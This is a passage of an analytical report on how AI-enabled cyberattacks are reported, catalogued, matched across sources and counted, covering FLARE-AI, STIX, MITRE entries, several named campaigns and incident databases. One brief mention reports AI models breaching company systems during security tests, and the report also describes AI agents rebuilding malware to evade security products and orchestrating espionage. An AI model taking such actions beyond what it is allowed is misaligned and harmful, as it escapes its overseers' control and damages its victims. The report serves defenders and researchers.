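Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with these systems. Reporters often can't find the right form. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead. Reporters who do find a form can't easily tell what it covers. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three through its vulnerability programme. The forms also classify problems differently, so a report written for one organisation is hard to reuse for another.

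Many forms have no field for details that the recipient needs. To repair a flaw, a developer has to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to fill in five forms. Even possessing evidence of child sexual abuse material can be a crime, but of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on it.

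Longpre and colleagues built their own form, FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves CSAM. If it involves CSAM, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and blocks the submission. The form uses the other two answers to sort the report into one of four types and choose the next questions. A reporter has to complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30. This is a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail.

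FLARE-AI turns each report into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information, such as the name of an AI system, so that software can recognise it. When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to any relevant security agencies and databases. The reporter chooses who receives it, or can download it without sending it to anyone. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

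This design should save reporters a lot of work, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The only testing so far has been sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found.

### Using a flaw form for misuse

FLARE-AI is mainly for outsiders who have found a flaw and want to tell the developer. In the hospital's case, the lab discovers the misuse and has to tell outsiders. The lab could use some of the form's fields, such as the attacker's methods and goals. But the fields that Longpre and colleagues describe include none specifically for the attacker's accounts, the date of the ban, warnings to victims or the lab's confidence in an attribution. The form also has a field for steps to reproduce the problem. These steps help a developer repair a flaw, but in a report on misuse they could give readers instructions for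 the crime.

Some of the form's labels could also mislead anyone counting cases of misuse. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report by someone who extracted part of an OpenAI model through testing and then disclosed it. The file marks "maliciousUse" as true, but that label only means that someone with bad intent *could* use the flaw. An analyst who searched a collection of these files for malicious use would find this researcher's test alongside real crimes. A form for misuse needs separate fields for what someone did and what others might do.

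FLARE-AI can convert its reports for several vulnerability catalogues and coordinators. The formats that Longpre and colleagues list don't include STIX, which many security products use to exchange threat information, so the hospital's security vendor would probably need another converter.

### What STIX can and cannot describe

A STIX file consists of objects, such as a server address, a piece of malware or a suspected attacker, and the relationships between them. The format works well for technical traces like these but is much less developed for describing the incident as a whole. The current version has an incident object, but the *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) from OASIS, the standards body responsible for STIX, calls it a stub that extensions are meant to complete.

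The suite is a draft of such extensions, and it would fix several weaknesses of today's threat reports. Each incident has a status, which should stay at "suspected" until there is enough evidence to change it. The sender can list how the incident came to light, date each event separately and state how precise each date is. Anthropic could therefore record that it detected GTG-1002 in September 2025 without making up an exact day. A sender who knows that there were no victims enters a zero, and if the number is missing, readers should assume that the sender isn't sharing it.

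The incident object has no field for an AI model, but the draft's general relationships could record some of what a model did. A sender can link an event to the person or tool that performed it. A lab could enter its coding agent as a tool, with its version, and link it to the events it carried out, then link the attacker to the rest. Readers would see which steps the AI performed instead of having to trust a single percentage for its share of the work.

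Prompts are harder to include. According to dogesec, a small security firm, STIX has no native object for natural language, so analysts end up putting prompts in description fields. The firm has published an unofficial extension that adds an object for the prompt. Analysts record what they think the prompt was meant to do, and how confident they are, in a separate indicator, so they can revise that judgement later without altering the evidence.

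The indicator in dogesec's example matches only one exact sentence, so an attacker can evade it by changing a word. In a later post, dogesec instead recommends rules that use a language model to recognise what a prompt is meant to achieve, however it is worded. Such rules should catch more attackers, but they are also more likely to flag a security tester who makes similar requests for a legitimate reason.

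*A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models* (Taehun and Hwankuk, 2025) proposes adding the identifier, name and score of defenders' AI models to STIX indicators. It does not cover the model the attacker used. Neither this proposal nor dogesec's has a field for the AI's share of the work or for an account's behaviour over time, such as responding to each refusal by splitting the request into smaller pieces.

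Other extensions may well exist, because OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) allows anyone to write one, including a private one for a small group. Labs and their partners could already be using one that nobody else has seen. Recipients are free to ignore any extension, so the hospital's software might load the server addresses from a lab's file and skip everything about the AI.

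### Attacks on AI and attacks using AI

Much of the work on AI threat information is about attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. In the hospital's case, the AI system is working normally and the target is somebody else. The two kinds of attack leave different evidence, so a format designed for one may be little use for the other.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what an AI-specific indicator of compromise could be. Its examples include the fingerprints of malicious model files, the names of repositories that host them, unusual patterns in training data and modified training scripts. A company could check the models it downloads against a list of such indicators before installing them. The list wouldn't help the hospital, because its attacker used a lab's ordinary model, with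 nothing wrong in the model's files or training data.

Some of the methods in the review might still transfer. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single character. Krawczyk and colleagues describe alternatives that give similar files similar codes, so software can measure how similar two files are by counting the positions where their codes differ. The codes 10110010 and 10110110, for example, differ in one of eight positions, which suggests a close match. Anthropic has found attackers who write reusable instructions for their AI agents. A lab could convert such instructions into one of these codes and let other labs look for near copies without sending them the text. Krawczyk and colleagues don't test this use, and a criminal might defeat it by having a model rewrite the instructions from scratch.

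MITRE ATLAS also focuses on attacks against AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against "AI-enabled systems". It is structured like ATT&CK and, according to the training company EC-Council, contained 170 techniques and 57 case studies in 2026. MITRE now updates it monthly and has begun publishing rapid reports on major AI security incidents, which makes it much more current than a catalogue with two releases a year.

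ATLAS would be the natural place to look up the technique if a criminal hijacked the hospital's own AI agent with hidden instructions, but it is a poor fit for a criminal who pays for an account and asks a model to write malware. That boundary is becoming less clear, as the security firm Zenity has contributed an entry, AML.T0096, that covers attackers who exploit AI services as part of a wider attack.

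ATT&CK now covers more attacks that use AI. Version 19, from April 2026, added techniques for querying public AI services and generating content, according to Hermes Codex, a security reference site. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced more "AI-enabled" techniques in version 20, released on 13 October, along with an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Guru and colleagues were using version 18 when they found that ATT&CK had no number for an agent running a whole attack. They proposed new categories for such behaviour and were discussing the catalogue's future with MITRE. MITRE's summary of version 20 includes no technique for running a whole attack autonomously, so that gap may remain.

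The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to help countries and institutions report AI incidents in the same way. It has 29 fields, 7 of them compulsory, and Longpre and colleagues found that it covered more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems. It has no public form, but some governments, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally. Its categories describe harms rather than attackers' tactics. A health ministry could use them to compare the attack on the hospital with a case in which a faulty AI system misdiagnosed patients, but they would give very little help to another lab trying to find the hospital's attacker among its own customers.

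### One case as a 15-field record

The table below uses GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, to show how much of a useful record can be filled in from a public report. Its 15 fields combine the basics of an incident report with details specific to AI misuse. The second column contains only what Anthropic published that month.

| Field | What Anthropic published | Filled? | Who could complete it |
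|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | GTG-1002 | Yes | |
| Type of event | Misuse, in the form of an attack using AI | Yes | |
| Reporter and source of evidence | Anthropic, from its own investigation | Yes | |
| Start of activity | Nothing | No | Anthropic |
| Date of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Yes | |
| AI product and model version | Claude Code, but no model version | Partly | Anthropic |
| Number and age of accounts | Nothing | No | Anthropic |
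| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes | |
| Targets | About 30 organisations, described by sector but not named | Partly | Anthropic, if the targets agree |
| Damage | A handful of break-ins, but no estimate of losses | Partly | The victims |
| Techniques | Descriptions, but no catalogue numbers | Partly | Anthropic or MITRE |
| Indicators of compromise | Nothing | No | Anthropic, or partners that received them |
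| Division of work | AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but no method of counting | Partly | Anthropic |
| Prompts | The attackers' cover story, but no full text | Partly | Anthropic |
| Response | Bans and notices, but no names of recipients | Partly | Anthropic, or the recipients |

The report fills five fields, partly fills seven and leaves three empty. Anthropic probably has the records to complete nine of the other ten. The exception is damage, which depends on what the victims lost. A CERT or vendor that investigated one of the break-ins could add indicators and describe the damage from it, but couldn't fill in the account details. Some fields may be empty for good reasons, such as a victim's wish for privacy, but an attacker would probably have gained little from learning the model's version or the number of banned accounts.

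Two later publications filled in the techniques field, with different results. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* is a machine-readable list of 26 techniques and sub-techniques, all credited to Anthropic's November report. Guru and colleagues counted 30, including three that aren't on MITRE's list: logging in to remote machines, exploiting remote services and archiving stolen data. They could examine Anthropic's evidence, whereas MITRE seems to have worked from the published account. They also used a different version of the catalogue, which did not contain one of MITRE's entries, T1683, "Generate Content". A record should therefore give the catalogue's version and a source for each entry, or readers may mistake a difference in classification for a difference in what happened.

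MITRE's list also shows that a list of techniques reveals little about the AI. One entry records that the attackers obtained access to Claude Code, but only the written comments describe how independently the tool worked. Software can't easily compare those comments across cases.

### Measuring the AI's share of the work

The field for how much of the work the AI did is the hardest to define. In one phase of GTG-1002, by Anthropic's timings, the AI worked for one to four hours and people spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the AI's share of the working time was between 86% and 99%. Its share would be far lower if measured by important decisions, which people made. All these figures could be correct, so a percentage means little unless the lab also records what it counted.

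Raw counts are more useful than estimates of the AI's share of the work. The records recovered from the Mexican government breach show about five AI-executed commands for each prompt. This ratio doesn't measure the AI's share, since one prompt may contain a detailed plan and the next only "continue". But anyone with the logs can repeat the count and compare it with other cases.

A record should give a source for even a simple count. Published accounts of the Mexican breach disagree on the number of victims. Check Point Research counted nine government agencies, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* reports at least ten victims, including a financial institution. A record of this case should keep both numbers, each with its source, until someone can explain the difference.

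### Protecting people named in the records

A complete record contains information that many recipients shouldn't have. In the hospital's case, the attacker's conversations with the model may include patients' files, so a lab that shared them in full would leak the stolen data again. The name on the account may also belong to a customer whose API key the attacker stole.

STIX lets the sender attach sharing labels to individual parts of an object. The lab could mark the server addresses TLP:GREEN, for the wider community, and the hospital's name TLP:RED, for named individuals only. But anyone who receives the whole file can read everything in it, regardless of the labels, so it is safer to send different versions to different recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. It also scans written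 answers for personal information.

FLARE-AI replaces the reporter's identity with a one-way hash, a code that nobody can directly turn back into a name. A lab could do the same with an attacker's email address, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match, unless the lab mixes a secret value into the calculation.

The format also needs to let labs clear people they wrongly reported. If a suspected hacker turns out to be a legitimate security tester, the lab can revoke the STIX object it shared about them. Other labs may already have closed the tester's accounts, and the correction helps only if their systems act on it. Each recipient should therefore check for revocations before and after banning anyone.

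### Circulating harmful prompts

A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards works for anyone who has it until the lab fixes the weakness. A lab that sends such a prompt to 100 organisations has to trust the employees and security of all of them. Preserving prompts as evidence, as SAFE's draft would require of its members, is much less risky than sharing them.

Keeping well-known jailbreaks secret achieves little. Krawczyk and colleagues list more than a dozen public collections of prompts for attacking language models, one of which has 602,000 samples. Labs could exchange jailbreaks like these fairly freely. New jailbreaks deserve more caution, and so do conversations about weapons, where the model's answers may be much more dangerous than the user's questions.

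Longpre and colleagues consulted experts on child safety, who recommended two separate reports. The full evidence would go only to an authority that can lawfully handle it, and everyone else would get a version without the sensitive material. Labs could treat weapons cases the same way. A government specialist would receive the whole conversation, while other labs would learn the general subject, the model involved and which safeguard failed.

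A lab that receives only the shorter version, without the prompt, can't test whether its own model has the same weakness. The lab that found the prompt could offer to run the test itself, with the other lab's permission, and report only whether the safeguards held. This would take longer than forwarding the prompt, but the delay is probably worth it for the few prompts that could help someone build a weapon.

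## Telling whether two reports describe the same case, and which came first

Even with complete records, it is hard to count attacks when several organisations describe the same one. In the hospital's case, the lab might report on an account it banned, the security vendor on new malware, and the CERT on ransomware at a medical centre. If each uses its own name for the attacker, a reader could easily conclude that there were three attacks.

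### A matching procedure

Two reports can describe the same malware, the same operation or the same attacker, and a match on one doesn't settle the others. Two criminal groups can use the same malware, for example, and one group can run many operations. Anyone comparing reports should first decide which of these to match, then go through the evidence in this order:

1. **File fingerprints and servers.** If both reports list the same fingerprint, they describe the same file. A shared server suggests a shared operator if the dates overlap and the attacker controlled the server. It means little if the address belongs to a legitimate service with thousands of users.
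2. **Victims and dates.** Two reports of break-ins at the same ministry in the same week probably describe one operation. The dates to compare are those of the activity, since publication can come months later.
3. **Techniques.** Most attackers use common techniques, so only unusual details count for much, such as the same prompt inside two programs.
4. **Names.** A name is somebody's conclusion from the other evidence. If an organisation says that two names mean the same thing, it matters whether it examined both cases or copied the link from someone else.

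The last step is to record a confidence level and the reasons for it. High confidence should require a shared fingerprint, a shared server the attacker controlled, or a clear statement from an organisation that examined both cases. Medium confidence is reasonable if several specific details agree and nothing contradicts them. Confidence should be low if only common techniques or names agree.

### LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL

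CERT-UA described LAMEHUG in July 2025. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware called PROMPTSTEAL.

Google links to samples on VirusTotal, so a researcher can compare their fingerprints with those of CERT-UA's files. The fingerprints might differ even if the malware is the same, because it has several variants. The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that CERT-UA had found three, and Google later saw new samples that contacted the attackers' server in a different way. The servers are also weak evidence, because SSSCIP says the attackers used legitimate systems they had broken into.

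The victims and dates are consistent across the two reports. Both organisations describe attacks on Ukraine. Google first saw the malware in June 2025, and CERT-UA received its first reports on 10 July.

Both programs use the same unusually specific techniques. They send requests to Alibaba's AI model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face, then use the answers to collect documents and information about the computer they run on. Google says PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator, and one of CERT-UA's files had "AI_generator" in its name.

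Google says explicitly that PROMPTSTEAL is the malware CERT-UA reported as LAMEHUG. This and the other evidence justify high confidence that the malware is the same.

The attacker's identity is less certain. CERT-UA attributed the attack to the Russian group APT28 with medium confidence. Google named APT28 without stating a confidence level. The MITRE ATT&CK entry of April 2026 says that LAMEHUG "has been attributed to APT28" and gives no confidence level either, so anyone who relies on that entry won't learn that CERT-UA's confidence was only medium.

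The Hacker News (2025) wrote "LAMEHUG (aka PROMPTSTEAL)" in September 2025, well before Google's report. MITRE's entry later listed PROMPTSTEAL as another name for LAMEHUG and added a single number, S9035, under which analysts and their software can file both names.

### GTG-20006 and CaptiveCrunch

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude in most of its work. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) had reported on CaptiveCrunch, a campaign that tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues to infect travellers' computers and steal access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments say Midnight Blizzard belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

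| | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the attackers | Storm-2945 | GTG-20006 |
| Link to Midnight Blizzard | "An operational sub-cluster" of it | Attribution "consistent with public reporting" |
| Dates | AI-assisted operations since February 2026, Wi-Fi tampering since early May | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| Hotel networks | Compromised in several countries, first point of entry unknown | Reached through at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
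| Windows malware | CornFlake and ChocoShell | CloudSyncSvc, PowerChrome and three others |
| Evidence of AI use | Includes the style of the code and its comments | The group's use of Claude |

Microsoft lists two file fingerprints, six server addresses and four web domains. The best test would be to check Anthropic's evidence for these. The companies may have done this privately, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. But file fingerprints are less reliable here than usual. Anthropic says that when a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Each rebuilt file would have a new fingerprint, so two companies could investigate the same operation and have no files in common.

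The victims and dates in the two reports match closely. Microsoft had not established how the attackers got into the hotel networks, but it noticed similar equipment and management systems at several hotels and suspected a shared service. Anthropic's finding about the Wi-Fi companies would explain this.

Both companies describe fake software updates, abuse of the same Microsoft sign-in procedure and malware that blocks security updates. Microsoft attributed CaptiveCrunch to Storm-2945, though it noticed that the tampering resembled an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28. Someone who matched only the techniques might have wrongly blamed APT28, the group behind LAMEHUG.

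Microsoft found that the CornFlake malware installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service", which is very close to CloudSyncSvc, the name Anthropic reported. The two may well be the same program, but attackers choose bland names like this to look legitimate, so another group could have chosen a similar one.

Anthropic itself cautiously makes the connection, saying Microsoft had published a report on "the method of theft and malware delivery used here". Microsoft, however, uses the name CaptiveCrunch for a campaign. Because different groups can share a method, Anthropic's wording doesn't establish that its case was part of that campaign.

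These descriptions support medium confidence that both companies saw the same hotel campaign. Finding the same fingerprint or attacker-controlled server in both companies' evidence would raise that confidence to high. Anyone recording the case should write that GTG-20006 "overlaps with" Storm-2945, not that they are the same. Anthropic's case also includes the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, which Microsoft doesn't mention in its report.

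The two reports also confirm the link to Midnight Blizzard less strongly than they seem to. Anthropic has its own evidence of Russian involvement, including a Russian-speaking operator and the choice of targets. But for the link to Midnight Blizzard it refers to public reporting, which may include Microsoft's report.

### Why organisations use their own names

A company usually names a group when several attacks in its own data appear to be connected. Microsoft sees its customers' computers and accounts, while Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, so they may draw a group's boundaries differently, and both may be right about what they can see. Microsoft divides Midnight Blizzard into smaller clusters, including Storm-2945 and Storm-2372. If Anthropic had filed its case under one of these clusters and Microsoft later redrew them, Anthropic's records would be wrong.

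Using several names for one group confuses everyone else. APT28 is also called Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard, Sednit, Sofacy, UAC-0001 and FROZENLAKE. Google has used both APT28 and FROZENLAKE for the group behind PROMPTSTEAL, and one passage of a second post uses only FROZENLAKE. Midnight Blizzard is also called APT29 and Cozy Bear (Paganini, 2026, *Russian Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Tokens*). A hospital's security team could easily mix up APT28 with APT29, or Forest Blizzard with Midnight Blizzard.

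Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike announced in June 2025 that they were matching up their different names for the same groups, without trying to create a single set of names. They said they had already matched more than 80 groups. This helps with well-known groups, but it can't settle a case like GTG-20006, where the published evidence doesn't show how far two groups overlap.

Catalogues can also miss names. Malpedia, a malware catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, links 37 GTG names to Anthropic's September 2026 report, but GTG-20006 isn't among them, so someone who searched those names for the Russian case would not find it.

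### Repetition, new evidence and inflated counts

A second report adds evidence if its publisher examined something that the first publisher did not. For example, Cato Networks analysed the LAMEHUG malware, found about 270 access tokens for Hugging Face, and concluded that the attackers were probably testing AI in Ukraine, not launching a full-scale operation. Google added its own sighting in June and its view that the tokens were probably stolen. SSSCIP's English summary reached more readers but added no new evidence of the attack.

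Catalogue entries also mostly repeat earlier reports. The MITRE ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 makes the case easier to compare with others. But outsiders have disputed the evidence for that campaign, and the entry adds no independent evidence because it relies on Anthropic's report.

Publications about the hotel campaign accumulated quickly. According to Microsoft, the security firm ReliaQuest reported part of it on 23 July 2026. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) told Thai readers about researchers' findings on attacks in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia. It said the campaign began in June, but Microsoft later traced the tampering to early May. A search for "CaptiveCrunch" may miss both earlier accounts, because Microsoft didn't publish the name until 31 July.

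| Case | Who published | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | CERT-UA, SSSCIP, Google, MITRE ATT&CK | 4 |
| Hotel Wi-Fi campaign | ReliaQuest, ThaiCERT, Microsoft, Anthropic | 4 |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, MITRE ATT&CK | 2 |
| Total | | 10 |

Counting each publication as a separate case would give ten cases instead of three, even without news articles. This ratio doesn't apply to AI misuse in general, because these three cases are well known and many others appear in only one report. Counting publications therefore exaggerates well-known cases the most, which can make a few types of attack look much more common than they are.

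Counting malware files has a similar problem. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Most of the rest were prototypes, security tests or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as bait. The 12 belonged to five families, and Unit 42's list of fingerprints assigns eight of the 12 to one family, FunkSec.

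But the data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, before the public knew about LAMEHUG, so it is a poor guide to 2026. A count of files can also understate a threat. One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe application, was found at more than 50 organisations.

### What "first AI-powered attack" could mean

After duplicates are removed, which case came first depends on what the AI did. An attacker can use AI to write a program that then runs without it, or build a program that calls a model while it runs. LAMEHUG is the second kind. In 2026, Google announced a "first" of the other kind, a criminal's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit. An AI agent that carries out an attack is a third kind of case, because it may use ordinary hacking tools.

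It also matters whether anyone used the program against a real target. Security people often describe malware as "in the wild", but some mean that someone has used it in an attack, and others mean only that they found it outside their own laboratory, for example on VirusTotal.

The date is just as ambiguous. Axios wrote that Ukraine's government first discovered PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025, but Google says it identified the malware in June. By these accounts, Google found it first, but CERT-UA published 111 days before Google did. Google also says it discovered PROMPTFLUX in early June, so it took about five months to publish that case. Neither organisation necessarily knew when the attackers wrote the programs.

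Finally, anyone who calls a case the first should make clear whose knowledge the claim is based on. "The first we have seen" covers only one company's records, which the company can usually check. "The first known" covers everyone's published work. To support "the first ever", someone would also need to know about attacks that nobody has reported.

### PromptLock

According to ThaiCERT, ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. The program used an open OpenAI model to write scripts that could search a computer, steal files and encrypt them. ESET (2025) announced it as "the first known AI-powered ransomware", but said that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished.

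ThaiCERT's 28 August report of ESET's discovery changed "first known" to "first-ever". Its headline called the malware the "First-Ever Ransomware Leveraging AI for File Encryption", though the text kept ESET's caveat about a proof of concept.

Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, built PromptLock with colleagues to show that a language model could run a whole ransomware attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned this two days after its announcement. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* says that the academics had contacted ESET and pointed to their paper. They also claimed a first, calling their system "the first threat model and research prototype of LLM-orchestrated ransomware".

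ESET updated its article on 3 September to say that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET handled this fairly well. It was cautious about claiming real use from the beginning, and it published the correction alongside the original claim. But the revised claim is true only if a university prototype counts as ransomware. "The first known prototype of AI-powered ransomware" would have been clearer.

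The correction didn't reach everyone. Two months later, Google included PROMPTLOCK in a table of AI malware it had detected in 2025. Google labelled it experimental and a proof of concept but didn't mention the university in the entry. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) then credited Google with "a notable first" that included PROMPTLOCK. CPO Magazine went further and listed it among malware "found to already be in use".

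Adding the publications by ESET, ThaiCERT and Google to the earlier table would bring its total to 13, but the number of real attacks would still be three. Counting files would overstate the number of attacks even more, because ESET lists seven fingerprints for PromptLock.

Criminals were already using AI for extortion. SecurityWeek cites Anthropic's August 2025 report, in which attackers used Claude Code to break into organisations, including healthcare providers, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. That case fits the description "AI-powered extortion" much better than PromptLock does, although it involved criminals using an AI tool rather than malware with a model built in.

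### Comparing the claims

In September 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, described a program called MalTerminal that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate malicious code. The researchers found it by searching a year of VirusTotal data for programs containing prompts or keys to AI services. *LABScon25 Replay* calls it "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware". MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI service that the company deprecated in early November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and it may have been a tool for security testers.

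In *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*, Underhill (2025) nevertheless attributes to SentinelLABS the claim that MalTerminal was the first such malware "found in the wild". The claim is defensible if the phrase means "found on VirusTotal", but many readers will take it to mean that the program had attacked someone.

| Case | Claim | What the AI did | Real attack? | Relevant dates |
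|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro: "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware" | Generated code while the program ran | No evidence of one | Probably written before November 2023, public in September 2025 |
| LAMEHUG | MITRE ATT&CK: "first known malware" to build AI into its attack by querying models on Hugging Face | Generated commands while the program ran | Yes | Public in July 2025 |
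| PROMPTSTEAL, the same malware | Google: "our first observation" of malware querying a model in live operations | The same | Yes | Seen in June 2025, in Google's report in November |
| PromptLock | ESET: "first known case of AI-powered ransomware" | Generated scripts while the program ran | No | Found in August 2025 |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic: "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" | Carried out much of the attack | Yes | Detected in September 2025, public in November |

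Most of these claims are compatible. MalTerminal seems to be the oldest of the programs, while LAMEHUG is the earliest in the table that attackers used against real targets. Google's claim is about the same malware as MITRE's and is limited to what Google had seen. The GTG-1002 claim is compatible with the others because it is about the first espionage campaign run by an AI agent. That claim has to be limited to espionage, because Claude Code also carried out attacks in the extortion case that Anthropic published in August 2025.

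MITRE's claim conflicts with the one for MalTerminal if "first known malware" means the first to call any model. It is easier to defend if it means the first to use a model on Hugging Face, because MalTerminal used OpenAI's service. MITRE created its entry seven months after SentinelLABS presented MalTerminal, so it could have avoided the ambiguity by writing that LAMEHUG was the first malware known to have used a model in attacks on real targets.

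The claim that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware has a similar weakness. It may still have been the first announced, but MalTerminal, which could generate ransomware code on request, was probably written almost two years earlier. ESET could not have known this in August 2025, because SentinelLABS had not yet presented its findings.

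## What the public incident databases can and cannot count

Anyone who wants to know how often people misuse AI, and whether misuse is growing, will probably look at a public incident database. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 entries, while the AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1828 by mid-November. Both cover all kinds of harm from AI and rely mainly on news, so much of the tenfold difference comes from how they collect and group stories.

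### How the five main collections work

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who submit news articles and sometimes court filings, academic papers or social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in whatever they happen to read. Editors group the reports into incidents, which can include alleged harm and near harm.

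The OECD's monitor does this work automatically. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident if harm has occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or neither. The software processes four days of news at a time, so a follow-up article published a week later may become a new entry. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry dated 30 July, covers break-ins at three organisations, which were control incidents, not misuse. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, covers the same break-ins. The four-day window can't explain every duplicate, because the monitor also has two entries dated 4 December for a single fall in the price of Bitcoin.

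Other entries combine several events. The OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) covers the hacking of hundreds of devices, the theft of government data and experts' warnings about the future.

The monitor also lists a lot of general news alongside cases of misuse. Of 17 entries near the top of its list in early December, 11 were hazards, including warnings from Bill Gates and the head of MI6, and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Another three were about broad trends or new rules. Only three described specific cases of AI misuse: a pupil who cheated in exams, a scammer who sent fake photos to an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, and a Vietnamese fabric seller who copied a designer's work.

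The other three collections are smaller or depend on these two. AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, relies on human editors. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) only classifies the AI Incident Database's reports, using language models and five schemes, so it can't contain a case that the database lacks.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) cover AI agents and similar systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and threat intelligence, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Several reports of one campaign produce one record, which avoids much of the double counting in the OECD's monitor. But a record can also describe a flaw that a researcher found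 before any criminal used it.

The collections grow at very different speeds. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incidents in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, fewer than two a day. The OECD monitor had about 18,935 entries around 10 November and added roughly 29 a day over the next 25 days.

| Collection | Size | What one entry represents | Speed | Share that is deliberate misuse |
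|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbered up to 1828 in November 2026 | An incident, or sometimes several related ones | Fewer than two a day | Probably about half or more in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 in December 2026 | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | About 29 a day | Unknown |
| AIAAIC | 2,872 together with the AI Incident Database, after merging duplicates | An incident or controversy | Unknown | Unknown |
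| MIT tracker | Depends on the AI Incident Database | An incident from that database, reclassified | Depends on that database | Depends on that database |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 in September 2026 | An event, campaign, advisory or flaw | Unknown | 23% are real attacks or attempts |

The two figures for misuse are not comparable. The estimate for the AI Incident Database comes from TechRound, which reports that deepfakes dominated the 346 cases from 2025, apparently accounting for 179. Most deepfakes that reach the database are probably deliberate. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, and their 23% can include attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use them.

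### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses multiply across the steps, so if 70% of cases passed each one, only about 12% would pass all six.

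The hospital's case could fail at several of these steps, for example if a local newspaper covered the ransomware without mentioning AI. A database built on public sources never includes a case that only a lab or an authority knows about.

The public databases could be missing many cases. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, more than twice the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025. Hardly any of those accounts could have had its own news story. The comparison is rough, because an account isn't an incident and many of the banned users may have harmed nobody.

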